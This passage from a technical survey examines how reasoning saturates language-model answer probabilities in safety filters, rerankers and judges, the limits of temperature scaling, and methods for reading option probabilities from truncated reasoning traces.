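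Even without exact ties, if harmless messages score 0.9999 and most harmful ones score lower, the operator can meet the limit on false alarms only by missing most of the harmful messages.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback on two tasks. Models labelled prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and judged whether answers were faithful to the documents supplied with them (hallucination detection). Each model answered with and without reasoning. To get a score, the researchers appended the opening of a JSON field for the verdict, took the logits of the two labels and normalised them to sum to 1.

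The table gives averages over nine safety datasets or six hallucination datasets, listing the result with reasoning before the result without it. Recall is the share of unsafe texts or hallucinations that the model catches. Lynx-8B is a Llama model fine-tuned for hallucination detection, and QwQ-32B is a general reasoning model.

| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms (%) | Recall at 5% false alarms (%) |
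|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 0.855 / 0.884 | 13.8 / 40.0 | 46.0 / 62.6 |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6 / 80.4 | 0.858 / 0.872 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 40.2 / 59.1 |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 83.0 / 71.9 | 0.876 / 0.843 | 35.4 / 46.5 | 60.5 / 59.0 |
| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8 / 81.4 | 0.921 / 0.889 | 39.2 / 51.8 | 69.1 / 65.6 |

Reasoning raised accuracy but lowered recall at the strict false-alarm limit in all four rows. On hallucinations, it also raised AUROC. AUROC averages over every false-alarm rate, so a better ranking in the middle can outweigh a worse one at the very top. An evaluator who reported only accuracy and AUROC would have recommended reasoning for hallucination detection, although it made the detector catch fewer hallucinations at the limit its operator cares about.

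Saturation causes problems at the top of the probability range when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% at the end. The worst case in the study is XSTest, which checks whether models flag harmless content too readily. With reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama model caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses at its default cut-off, but it also flagged 17.9% of the safe ones. When it was allowed to flag at most 1% of the safe responses, its recall was zero with reasoning and 78.2% without. The recall figures don't show whether exact ties or badly ordered scores were responsible, and reasoning also made the model less accurate on this dataset.

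Saturation does less harm when a model makes few false alarms at its default cut-off. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at that cut-off. Its recall at the 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the two scores raised recall to 79.2%, so on this dataset each score contained information the other lacked.

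The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. When Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a stated confidence as well as a verdict, its average recall on the safety datasets, still measured from the token probabilities, was 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. The 16.8% is about twice the 8.1% in the table, though the model weights are the same. The direction of the result is more reliable than the 2.9-fold or fourfold difference.

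### Relevance and quality scores

Search engines often use a language model as a reranker, which reorders an initial list of passages to put the best ones first. A pointwise reranker scores each passage separately by the probability that it's relevant. If ten passages all get 0.999, their order is close to arbitrary.

Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, trained two pointwise rerankers on the same set of about 386,000 examples. One learned to answer "true" or "false" immediately, while the other learned to write out DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first. They measured ranking with NDCG@10, which scores the top ten results out of 100 and rewards placing the most relevant passages highest. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and BRIGHT, whose queries need more reasoning. The share of middling scores comes from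 one of the MS MARCO test sets.

| Reranker | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | MS MARCO | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without reasoning | 11.4% | 62.4 | 31.0 |
| Trained with reasoning | almost none | 57.4 | 27.8 |
| Trained with reasoning, reasoning switched off | 21.4% | 58.8 | 30.8 |
| Trained with reasoning, average of eight traces | 20% | 59.2 | 30.7 |

With its reasoning switched off, the second model was worse at classifying passages as relevant or irrelevant but better at ranking them. One of its reasoning traces shows how this can happen. The query was about how to help a jammed finger, and the passage mostly compared jammed fingers with broken ones, mentioning a splint in passing. The model called the passage "somewhat relevant", reasoned that it had to judge whether the passage was relevant rather than complete, and answered "true", which gave a score of 0.999. The reranker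 trained without reasoning gave the same passage 0.374.

The average over eight traces was 0.877 for this passage, about what we would see if one of the eight gave a different answer from the rest. Averaging only helps where traces disagree, and on some tasks they rarely do. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, resampled the reasoning of a safety filter for text and images and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of those on images changed. For most items, the average over such traces would be as extreme as the probability from a single trace.

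A later study, *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), confirms that reasoning hurts pointwise reranking but casts doubt on whether extreme scores fully explain why. It compared models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, direct scoring did better in nearly every comparison, with an exception for Qwen2.5-14B on BRIGHT, which scored 22.6 with reasoning and 22.1 without. To make the scores less extreme, the researchers also trained models on relevance grades from 0 to 4 as well as true/false labels. This improved both kinds of reranker, but the reasoning versions still trailed by 2.0 to 11.3 points on two MS MARCO test sets. Reinforcement learning raised the reasoning models' classification accuracy to the level of direct scoring in eight of nine comparisons, but they still ranked documents less well in all nine.

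Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write its label, then a rationale, then the same label again. Ranking passages by the first label gave an NDCG@10 of 72.7 on one test set, and ranking by the second gave 68.2. They attribute the drop to the rationale, which they think can't carry fine differences in relevance. The test doesn't quite isolate that effect, because the model could have copied the second label from the first, and copying alone would make the second label nearly certain. The rationale also can't strictly limit the information available to the model, since the model can still read the query and passage after writing it. It seems more likely that the model has learned to rely on the rationale and neglect the query and passage.

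Judge models, which are language models that grade other models' answers, lose gradations in much the same way. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares taking the most likely grade on a scale from 1 to 9 with taking the probability-weighted mean of all nine grades. Taking the most likely grade often produces ties. When Llama-3.1-8B graded without reasoning, it gave the same top grade to both responses in 35% of the pairs in RewardBench, a set of paired responses with known preferences. The mean picked the better response in 69% of those tied pairs. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also finds that scoring from the whole distribution usually beats taking a single grade.

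When a model grades responses, a chain of thought narrows its probability distribution over the grades. On RewardBench, the distribution's average standard deviation for GPT-4o was 0.103 without a chain of thought and 0.039 with one on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.8 and 0.3 of a grade on the original scale. Removing the chain of thought raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when the mean of the distribution was used as the score, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% when the most likely grade was used, as one would expect if the lost spread had been useful. For GPT-4o, the gain with the mean was only 0.6 percentage points.

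Wang and colleagues used brief explanations from ordinary models, so their figures may understate or overstate the effect of a reasoning model's long traces. Reasoning also sometimes helps more than the lost spread hurts. Most small judges did much better with a chain of thought when they had to name the better of two responses instead of grading each. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on the MT-Bench dataset. The model did so poorly without reasoning that its initial probabilities may have held little worth preserving.

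### Can rescaling repair the scores?

The obvious repair is to flatten the probabilities after the fact with a higher temperature $T$, which evaluators usually fit on labelled examples. With two options, this simply divides the log-odds by $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p_T}{1-p_T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Temperature scaling can greatly improve calibration. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found every general-purpose model it tested substantially overconfident, with best temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Fitting one temperature per model reduced the expected calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. After such a correction, a rule like "send anything under 90% to a human" comes much closer to selecting the cases where the model is less than 90% likely to be right.

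Temperature scaling does not change the order of the items. Suppose a harmless message has a probability of 0.9999 of being unsafe and a harmful one has 0.999. At $T = 5$ these become 0.86 and 0.80. The new probabilities look far more reasonable, but the harmless message still ranks higher, so any cut-off that flags the harmful message also flags the harmless one. Converting to log-odds also preserves the order. Chegini and colleagues plotted QwQ-32B's scores on a log-odds scale, which made it easier to see that reasoning had pushed more safe texts above the 1% cut-off, but the change of scale did not move any of those texts back below it.

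*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of when reasoning models should abstain, notes in its methods that with two options, changing the temperature never changes how answers rank by confidence. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) shows this in practice on yes/no questions about cause and effect, where higher temperatures reduced Gemma-31B's calibration error but hardly changed its AUROC. Similarly, no order-preserving rescaling of the finished scores could undo the ranking losses that Welch and colleagues measured in vision-language models.

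With three or more options, changing the temperature can change how questions rank by top-option probability, because it affects one strong rival differently from several weak ones. For example, it can reverse the ranking of two four-option questions if the top option leads one rival by 5 logits and the other two by 20 on the first question, but leads all three by 6.5 on the second.

| Temperature | Top probability, one strong rival | Top probability, three equal rivals |
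|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.550 |

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives a similar example and describes such reversals as very rare, because two items swap places only at isolated temperatures. Reversals may be more common than that in saturated models. A fitted temperature of 5 or 9 is far from 1, and every pair with a single crossing point in between will have swapped. But the usual fitting procedure is not designed to make these swaps rank right answers above wrong ones.

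Raising the temperature flattens a judge's distribution over grades, which gives more weight to the less likely grades and can change how the responses rank by mean grade. Wang and colleagues kept the temperature at 1, so their results don't show whether a higher temperature would recover what the chain of thought removed.

Rescaling is enough when the scores already rank the items correctly and the evaluator only needs them on a usable scale. For a two-option task, the ranking is easy to check in advance because rescaling doesn't change AUROC or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. If these are poor, changing the temperature won't improve them.

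Chegini and colleagues' figures suggest that saturated scores sometimes retain a useful order. On the safety datasets, QwQ-32B's bare verdicts after reasoning had 79.2% recall and 17.3% false alarms, which would give an AUROC of about 0.81. The probabilities behind those verdicts gave 0.858, so they still ranked some items correctly within each verdict, though not at the top, where the strict limit applies. Müller and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that once the gaps between logits become very large, the differences between them are mostly noise, and they give this as a reason for not running a temperature sweep.

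Rounding can also erase the order of the items. Even in 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once its log-odds exceed about 17, and changing the temperature cannot separate two items that are both stored as 1. An evaluator who may want to rescale later should therefore save the full-precision logits of all the options instead of the probabilities.

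## How is an answer probability read from a truncated trace?

The answer probability can instead be read at a checkpoint, before the trace reaches its conclusion, because rescaling the final probabilities can't restore an order they have lost.

### A reading, step by step

The pseudocode below combines two protocols for multiple-choice questions. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken et al., 2026) cuts each trace at every tenth of its length. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) cuts at fixed token counts and keeps stricter records. Both studies used three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models.

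```
trace = all tokens the model writes before its final answer
for share in 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1:
    kept  = first ceil(share * length(trace)) tokens of trace
    input = question + kept + closing suffix
    p     = softmax(logits of the next token after input)
    for each option:
        raw[option] = sum of p over the option's one-token spellings
    mass  = sum of raw over all options
    for each option:
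        scaled[option] = raw[option] / mass
    save share, raw, mass, scaled
```

The saved trace has to stop before the final answer begins, or the last reading will just copy that answer. The closing suffix ends the reasoning with the end-of-thinking token and sometimes adds an answer prefix, such as "The answer is (", after which a letter is the natural next token.

One run of the network over this input, called a forward pass, gives the logits for the next token. The model generates no text, so the same trace and checkpoint always give the same reading, apart from tiny numerical differences. All the randomness comes from the trace, so Ballon and colleagues repeated their experiments with three traces per question, and Carlon and colleagues used up to eight.

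The answer probabilities should come from the plain softmax (temperature 1), whatever sampling settings produced the trace. For example, the recommended temperature for generating Qwen3 traces is 0.6. Using it to compute the answer probabilities as well would turn a ratio of 2 to 1 between two options into 3.2 to 1.

Many tokenizers have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front. Carlon and colleagues add the probabilities of the two tokens where both exist. Ballon and colleagues count only the "A" without a space, and report that the version with a space took several tokens in every model they tested. The two papers used the same models, so checking the tokenizer is safer than relying on either description.

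Suppose that, with the trace cut off at the halfway point, the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "A" and 0.02 to "A" with a space, for a total of 0.42 on option A. The other options have probabilities of 0.21, 0.14 and 0.03.

| Option | Raw probability | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.263 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.175 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.038 |
| Valid-option mass | 0.80 | |

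Each rescaled value is the raw one divided by 0.80. The missing 0.20 went to other tokens.

### Why the mass has to be reported

The rescaled column would be the same if the raw values were a hundred times smaller, with 0.0042 on A and a total of 0.008. The model would then be almost certain to write something other than a letter, and the ratios between the letters might reflect little more than which letter it tends to produce in contexts that don't call for an answer letter.

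The mass also limits how wrong the reading can be. If the model had started with a word such as "The" and then named an option, some of the missing 0.20 would have gone to A, B, C or D, so A's true share is between 0.42 and 0.62. A stays ahead even if B gets all of the missing 0.20, because A's lead over B is 0.21. With a mass of 0.70 and the same lead, B could have been ahead.

In one example of how a reading can go wrong, Ballon and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell between the 90% and 100% points of the trace, while the other models kept improving. They attributed the fall to a LaTeX command that draws a box around an answer. The table shows full-trace readings on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions with up to ten options.

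| Model | Traces with the box command | Average probability off the letters | Accuracy with the command | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 5.1% | 41.7% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | 25.5% | 33.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9% | 1.9% | 24.0% | 77.6% |

The first two columns are close for all three models, as we would expect if a trace with the command made the model start its answer with a box, leaving almost no probability for the letters. A usually had the largest share of what remained. For Qwen3-8B, A was the top letter in 68.3% of the readings with the command and 11.4% of those without it. If we had looked only at the rescaled probabilities, these readings would have looked like ordinary answers.

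It's easy to lose the mass, the total probability on the answer letters, by accident. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied the softmax to the logits of only the four answer letters. This gives exactly the rescaled probabilities, because the total over the vocabulary cancels out, but it doesn't keep the mass, which the evaluator has to record separately.

### From a test of faithfulness to a reading of confidence

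Researchers were cutting traces short and asking for early answers before reasoning models existed, but for a different purpose. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model's stated reasoning influenced its answer. If the model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, the removed sentences probably didn't decide it. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post hoc.

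Lanham and colleagues prompted a 175-billion-parameter assistant model to think step by step on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 pieces of reasoning per question. They cut each piece after every sentence, starting with no sentences, and asked for the answer again at each cut. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. They collected the probabilities of the options along the way but measured only whether the answer stayed the same, so a fall in its probability from 0.95 to 0.55 would have counted as no change.

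Their traces averaged four sentences, so taking a reading after every sentence took little compute. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens. Ballon and colleagues print a 7,639-token Qwen3-4B trace for one question about the density of planets. A trace that long usually has too many sentences to take a reading after each one, so the evaluator has to choose where to cut. The model may also examine an option, drop it and come back to it, so the readings can rise and fall many times.

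Lanham and colleagues could end the reasoning with an ordinary follow-up question from the user. Reasoning models put their trace in a marked block, so the evaluator has to close that block in the format the model was trained to use.

### Where to cut

Cutting each trace at fixed percentages of its tokens gives every question an answer probability at every checkpoint, which makes averages easy to compare. It requires the full trace, because the 50% point is unknown until the model finishes. It also treats very different amounts of reasoning as equal. The 50% checkpoint comes after 300 tokens in a 600-token trace, but after about 3,820 in a 7,639-token trace.

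Fixed token counts are better for measuring what a model can do with a given budget, and the evaluator can apply them while the model is still writing. But traces finish at different times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Carlon and colleagues found that only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces and 9.1% of gpt-oss-20b's were still running at 8,192 tokens. Readings from those traces alone cover only the questions on which the model reasons longest, which are probably the hard ones. Carlon and colleagues therefore report how many traces are still running at each checkpoint. When they calculate accuracy, they also include the final answers of traces that have already finished. Token counts are also not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers.

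Both kinds of cut can fall in the middle of a thought. When Ballon and colleagues cut gpt-oss-20b's trace for the planet question at 10%, the truncated text ended with a density of "approx 5", although the model had written 5.5. Cutting at the end of a sentence, paragraph or reasoning step avoids this. Boppana and colleagues cut at the blank lines between paragraphs. The cuts are then unevenly spaced, because one paragraph may restate the question while the next contains most of the solution.

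Even a clean cut can mislead if it comes before the model has matched its conclusion to an option letter. The planet question labels its four planets a to d, then lists them in a different order as options A to D. In its trace, gpt-oss-20b concludes that planet c is the densest, and only near the end works out that planet c is option D. A checkpoint between these two steps could well produce C as the forced answer. The evaluator would then record a switch from C to D, although the model's choice of planet had not changed.

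### Which probability to follow

One reading can give several different "confidences", depending on which option's probability is used. In the worked example, the top option has a probability of 0.525. If the correct answer is B, the probability of the correct answer is 0.263. If the model answers C at the end of its trace, the probability of its eventual answer is 0.175.

The probability of the eventual answer is the natural measure for studying when a model settles, and Ballon and colleagues use it. It needs no answer key, but it can't be computed during a run because the eventual answer isn't known yet. Part of its rise along the trace also follows from how it is defined, as noted earlier. The usable measure for deciding whether to trust an answer at a checkpoint is the probability of the option that leads at that point.

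Tracking the correct answer's probability through a reasoning trace shows whether the reasoning helps or hurts. *FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Its benchmark consists of realistic pictures, each with one detail that contradicts common sense, such as a traffic light with the red lamp at the bottom. Each multiple-choice question offers the detail shown in the picture, the detail people would normally expect, another wrong answer and an option saying that the correct answer isn't listed. The researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt to avoid steering the reasoning, then recorded the correct option's probability at the end of each reasoning step and grouped the resulting curves by shape.

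In over 70% of cases, the model favored a wrong option from the start and the correct option's probability fell towards zero. In the rest, the correct option led at first, then abruptly lost its lead after the model described something that wasn't in the picture. The curves show when the correct option lost probability, but not which option gained it. The evaluator needs the probabilities of all the options to tell whether the model chose the common-sense answer or the other wrong one.

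Yin and colleagues also asked each question six times, once for each possible order of the first three options, because models can favor a letter regardless of which answer it stands for. InternVL3-8B found the correct answer 49.6% of the time when it was option A and 30.5% when it was option B, although each letter was correct equally often. Averaging each answer's probability over the orders removes most of this bias but requires generating several traces per question.

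An evaluator who saves the raw probability of every option at every checkpoint can later look up the probability of the correct answer, the model's eventual answer or the most probable option at each checkpoint. Saving all of them takes negligible storage.

### Putting the trace back into the model

A trace is a sequence of token IDs, and converting it to text and back doesn't always return the same sequence. The model may have generated a word as two tokens that the tokenizer would encode as one. The text is identical, but the model receives a slightly different input from the sequence it generated. The risk is greatest at the cut, where half a word or number can merge with the start of the suffix.

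Carlon and colleagues avoid the problem by joining the stored token numbers of the prompt, the trace and the suffix. Where they had only a run's text, they use the run as supporting evidence. Ballon and colleagues decoded each truncated trace to text before putting it back. Decoding is unavoidable when one model reads a trace from another model with a different tokenizer, because the same token numbers stand for different text. If the original prompt asked for brief reasoning, the evaluator should keep that prompt when reading the answer probability, unless the aim is to test the trace without it.

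The suffix then has to end the trace in the model's own format. Published suffixes differ mainly in whether they also start the answer.

| Model | What the suffix adds after the cut | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 175-billion-parameter assistant | A new question from the user, asking for the single most likely answer, and the start of the reply, up to an opening bracket | Lanham and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The end-of-thinking token, then the start of a JSON record, up to the quotation mark that opens its "answer" field | Boppana and colleagues |
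| gpt-oss | A marker that ends the reasoning message, then markers that open the final answer | Ballon and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | A sentence saying that the user's time is limited and the solution must come now, then the end-of-thinking token and a blank line | Ballon and colleagues |

The DeepSeek-R1 suffix matches its prompt, which specified a JSON answer. Boppana and colleagues chose the suffixes that most often produced a letter immediately. Ballon and colleagues needed no answer prefix for gpt-oss, since the system instruction to reply with a single letter was enough. With the full trace, at most 0.2% of the probability fell outside the answer letters.

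An answer prefix raises the valid-option mass, but it can also hide that the model would otherwise have written "I'm not sure yet", because the open bracket forces it to produce a letter. It makes sense to try two suffixes on a small sample and check whether the readings agree. Ballon and colleagues repeated their Qwen3 readings with a suffix that closes the reasoning without the sentence about limited time, and found the same overall patterns. Those patterns are averages over many questions, so an individual reading could still depend on the wording. Agreement between suffixes also doesn't show that a forced answer matches the one the model would have given later.

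Researchers can check the whole procedure at the end of the trace by comparing the answer it gives with the model's own answer. Carlon and colleagues found that the two agreed in 98.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, test and prompt. A much lower rate would suggest a fault in the suffix, the spellings or the handling of tokens.

They also tested the truncation method with 96 made-up questions that contained no clue to the answer. One scripted trace named the answer at the start, and another named it between tokens 64 and 512. With the traces cut at 64 tokens, readings were right 100% of the time for the early-answer trace and 25% for the late-answer trace, which is chance with four options. At 512 tokens, both reached 100%. An evaluator can build such a test in an hour, and it would show whether traces are being cut in the wrong place.

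### Cost and access

Generating the trace is the slow step, because the model produces it one token at a time. As it does so, it stores intermediate results for each token. These results depend only on that token and the text before it, so they remain valid after the evaluator discards the later tokens. Reading the answer probability then takes only a short pass over the suffix.

Suppose the prompt has 300 tokens, the trace 8,000 and the suffix 20, and the evaluator wants ten readings, one after each 10% of the trace. With the stored results, the model processes 200 extra tokens. Without them, it rereads the prompt and the truncated trace for each reading, about 47,000 tokens in total. This is still usually much faster than writing 47,000 tokens, because a model can read many tokens in parallel. Measuring agreement across ten more full runs of the same length would require writing 80,000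 tokens.

In practice, the budget depends mostly on the number of traces. For one experiment, Carlon and colleagues generated 36,000 traces (500 questions, nine prompts per question and eight repetitions of each prompt) and cut each trace at two points, which gave 72,000 readings.

Access to the model is often a harder limit than cost. The evaluator needs the raw trace, a way to insert a shortened version into the model's reasoning block and close it, and the probabilities of all the options. Running an open-weight model on their own hardware gives the evaluator all three. The four 2026 papers report checkpoint readings only from open-weight models. Yin and colleagues measured the accuracy of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their official interfaces, but tracked probabilities through the reasoning only in InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL.

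A hosted model can fail on any of the three. If the provider returns a summary of the reasoning, a truncated summary is weak evidence of the model's state halfway through, because the model never based its answer on that text. If the interface accepts text only as a user's message or a finished earlier reply, the model reads the trace as part of the conversation instead of continuing its own reasoning.

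To check whether inserted reasoning reaches the model, an evaluator can insert a trace that argues for a clearly wrong option, close the trace, and see whether the answer changes. In the trace-swapping experiments described earlier, more than 90% of answers followed the swapped-in reasoning, so an answer that never changes suggests that the interface dropped the inserted text.

If a service returns only the 20 most likely tokens, some answer letters may be missing. Boppana and colleagues kept a letter's logit only if the letter was in this list. A missing letter can't be more likely than the last token on the list, so its probability is below 0.05 and usually far lower. Leaving it out hardly affects the leading option's probability, but letters are more likely to be missing when there are ten options, each of which may have two spellings. Carlon and colleagues found that top-20 readings reproduced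 the general shape of their accuracy curves, but they based their main results on the full vocabulary.

### Answers of several tokens

Some answers don't fit in one token. If the answer $y$ consists of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ and $s$ is the suffix, the token probabilities multiply:

$$p(y \mid x, r_{\le t}, s) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} p(y_k \mid x, r_{\le t}, s, y_{<k})$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities should include the probability of whatever ends the answer. Suppose the options run from 1 to 10 and the tokenizer splits 10 into "1" and "0". If "1" has a probability of 0.60 and is followed by "0" a quarter of the time and by the end of the answer otherwise, option 10 has a probability of 0.15 and option 1 has 0.45. Reading only the first token would assign all 0.60 to option 1.

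The product of token probabilities also tends to be smaller for longer answers, so a six-word option can score lower than a two-word one because of its length. Averaging the log-probability per token reduces this effect, but the result is no longer a probability. Labeling the options with letters is simpler where possible.

Open-ended questions have no answer options, so they have no valid-option mass. For Omni-MATH-2, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, Carlon and colleagues let the model write an answer after the cut and had GPT-5 mini judge whether it was correct. This gives a right-or-wrong mark at each checkpoint instead of a probability. An evaluator could get a graded score by sampling several short answers from the same checkpoint, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the fraction of answers in the largest group.

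## Do earlier readings carry more information, or only more spread?

Answer-option probabilities usually vary more between questions at an early checkpoint than at the end of the trace. This extra spread carries information only if it is related to something outside the reading, such as whether the answer is right or how much people disagree about it. If an evaluator replaced every saturated 0.999 with a random number between 0.5 and 1, the new scores would have a standard deviation of 0.14 but an AUROC of 0.5.

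The usefulness of an early reading also depends on which answer the evaluator wants to judge. Suppose a model, forced to answer halfway through its trace, gives B a probability of 0.45. B is wrong, but by the end of the trace the model has reached the correct answer, C. The low probability was a good warning about the forced answer, but it would mislead an evaluator who wanted to judge the final one. In experiments by Ballon and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b answered 42.3% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly without a trace and 73.1% with the full trace, so its answer must have changed on at least three questions in ten.

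### Does the content of the trace move the probabilities?

A longer truncated trace could change the probabilities simply because it gives the model more text. To test this, Ballon and colleagues compared each truncated trace with three substitutes of the same length: random tokens, the opening of a trace about another question, and the model's own trace with its tokens shuffled.

The table shows how much the full-length version of each text changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

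| Model | Accuracy without a trace | Own trace | Random tokens | Another question's trace | Own trace, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

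Random text made almost no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the gains. Shuffled traces kept between a fifth and a third of the gains. A shuffled trace contains the same numbers, technical terms and option letters as the original, and each appears just as often.

All five models did worse with reasoning about another question than with random tokens. The researchers took the opening of a trace at least as long as the original, so the borrowed text often stopped before its conclusion. Even without naming a final letter, it could still mislead the model. On GPQA Diamond, the borrowed traces did less damage, with changes between −5.7 and +3.0 points.

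Carlon and colleagues found the same ranking at fixed token counts. With the cut-off points pooled, Qwen3-14B's forced answers were right 52% of the time after its own traces, 43% after shuffled traces, 39% after random tokens and 34% after another question's trace.

The content of a truncated trace therefore affects the forced answer. But these comparisons measure accuracy, and a model's answers can improve while its probabilities remain a poor guide to which answers are right. An evaluator could repeat the random-token test and measure the spread of the probabilities. If meaningless text of the same length spreads them as widely as real reasoning does, much of the spread at the checkpoint isn't due to the reasoning.

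### How far apart are right and wrong answers?

The probability of the eventual answer rose along the trace in every model except Qwen3-8B, where it dropped at the last checkpoint. With the full trace, this probability averaged between 93.8% and 99.9% on MMLU-Pro in the other four models, although they got 20% to 30% of the questions wrong.

Ballon and colleagues then compared the average probability of the top option for right and wrong forced answers at each checkpoint. Before the end of the trace, it was 5 to 15 percentage points higher for right answers on GPQA Diamond and 10 to 30 points higher on MMLU-Pro. As the trace got longer, confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The gap between them stayed roughly level on GPQA Diamond and shrank in most models on MMLU-Pro. With the full trace, it fell towards zero on both tests, again except in Qwen3-8B. Ballon and colleagues suggest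 that early checkpoints might separate right from wrong answers better than the full trace does.

This is the most direct support for reading the probabilities early, but a gap between averages doesn't determine how well the scores rank the answers. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve, with averages 10 points apart. The AUROC is 0.61 if both curves have a standard deviation of 25 points, and 0.92 if it is 5 points. Scores at the end of the trace are close together as well as close to 1, so they could still rank the answers usefully even if the gap between averages is tiny. The rejection ratios in vision-language models, described earlier, suggest that they often don't, but those came from other models and tasks.

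The set of wrong answers also changes from one checkpoint to the next. Ballon and colleagues compared forced answers without a trace to forced answers with the full trace, and found that most of the accuracy gains came from questions that went from wrong to right. A smaller share went from right to wrong, 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro and 7% to 11% on GPQA Diamond. The wrong answers at the start include many on questions the model hasn't yet worked through, so low confidence in them is expected. By the end, the remaining wrong answers are those that the reasoning supported or failed to correct. This change in the questions could explain some of the fall in the gap, even if the probabilities were just as informative about any given question.

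To avoid this problem, the evaluator can mark each *final* answer as right or wrong once and test the readings from every checkpoint against those same marks. Any difference in AUROC between 50% and 100% of the trace then comes from the scores, because the questions in each group stay the same. The evaluator can also test the probability that the final answer had at the earlier checkpoint. If the final answer is C, and halfway through the trace C had a probability of only 0.15 while B had 0.60, the 0.15 may be a better warning that C is wrong.

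A gap can grow without confidence becoming more informative. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B's gap jumped at the last checkpoint, where the model had its full trace, because of the LaTeX-box fault described in the previous section. The fault left little probability on any letter, and about two thirds of the affected readings counted as wrong.

We estimate from the model's accuracy with and without the box that boxed traces made up about 47% of the readings marked wrong and 15% of those marked right. If the top letter has a probability of about 0.05 after a boxed trace and close to 1 otherwise, this fault would make average confidence about 30 points lower for the readings marked wrong, even if confidence did not otherwise distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

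The reading method also caused some of the wrong marks. In the stopped-runs study, Carlon and colleagues parsed the answers Qwen3-8B gave when it finished by itself, and the model was right on 72.2% of 500 MMLU-Pro questions. The forced readings after a full trace were right on 61.1% of the whole test. The samples differ, but forced readings without the box command were right 71.6% of the time, which suggests that the command caused most of the shortfall. A low score therefore predicted that the *reading* would be wrong, but it was weak evidence about the answer the model would have given by itself.

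### Are early probabilities any better as probabilities?

The gap between right and wrong answers concerns only the top option. Log loss and the Brier score take into account how much probability the reading gave to the correct option, wherever it ranked. If $q_i$ is the rescaled probability of option $i$ and $c$ is the correct option,

$$\text{log loss} = -\ln q_c, \qquad \text{Brier} = (1-q_c)^2 + \sum_{i \ne c} q_i^2$$

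Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. This version of the Brier score adds up the errors on all the options, so it runs from 0 to 2. Log loss has no upper limit. If the correct option has a probability of 0.01, the log loss is 4.6, and if it has a probability of $10^{-12}$, the log loss is 27.6. The Brier score is nearly the same in the two cases.

A reading that gives every option the same probability is a useful baseline. With four options, it has a log loss of 1.39 and a Brier score of 0.75. With ten, the figures are 2.30 and 0.90.

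Carlon and colleagues used these scores to compare long and short reasoning. The gpt-oss models have a setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort. For each question, the researchers let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut a high-effort trace on the same question to the same number of tokens. In the rare cases where the high-effort trace was shorter, they used all of it. They read the option probabilities from both traces using the same closing text.

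Each cell gives the value for the finished low- or medium-effort trace first and the value for the truncated high-effort trace second. The last column shows how often the correct option had a probability below 0.0001.

| Model, test and effort | Accuracy (%) | Log loss | Brier | Correct option below 0.0001 (%) |
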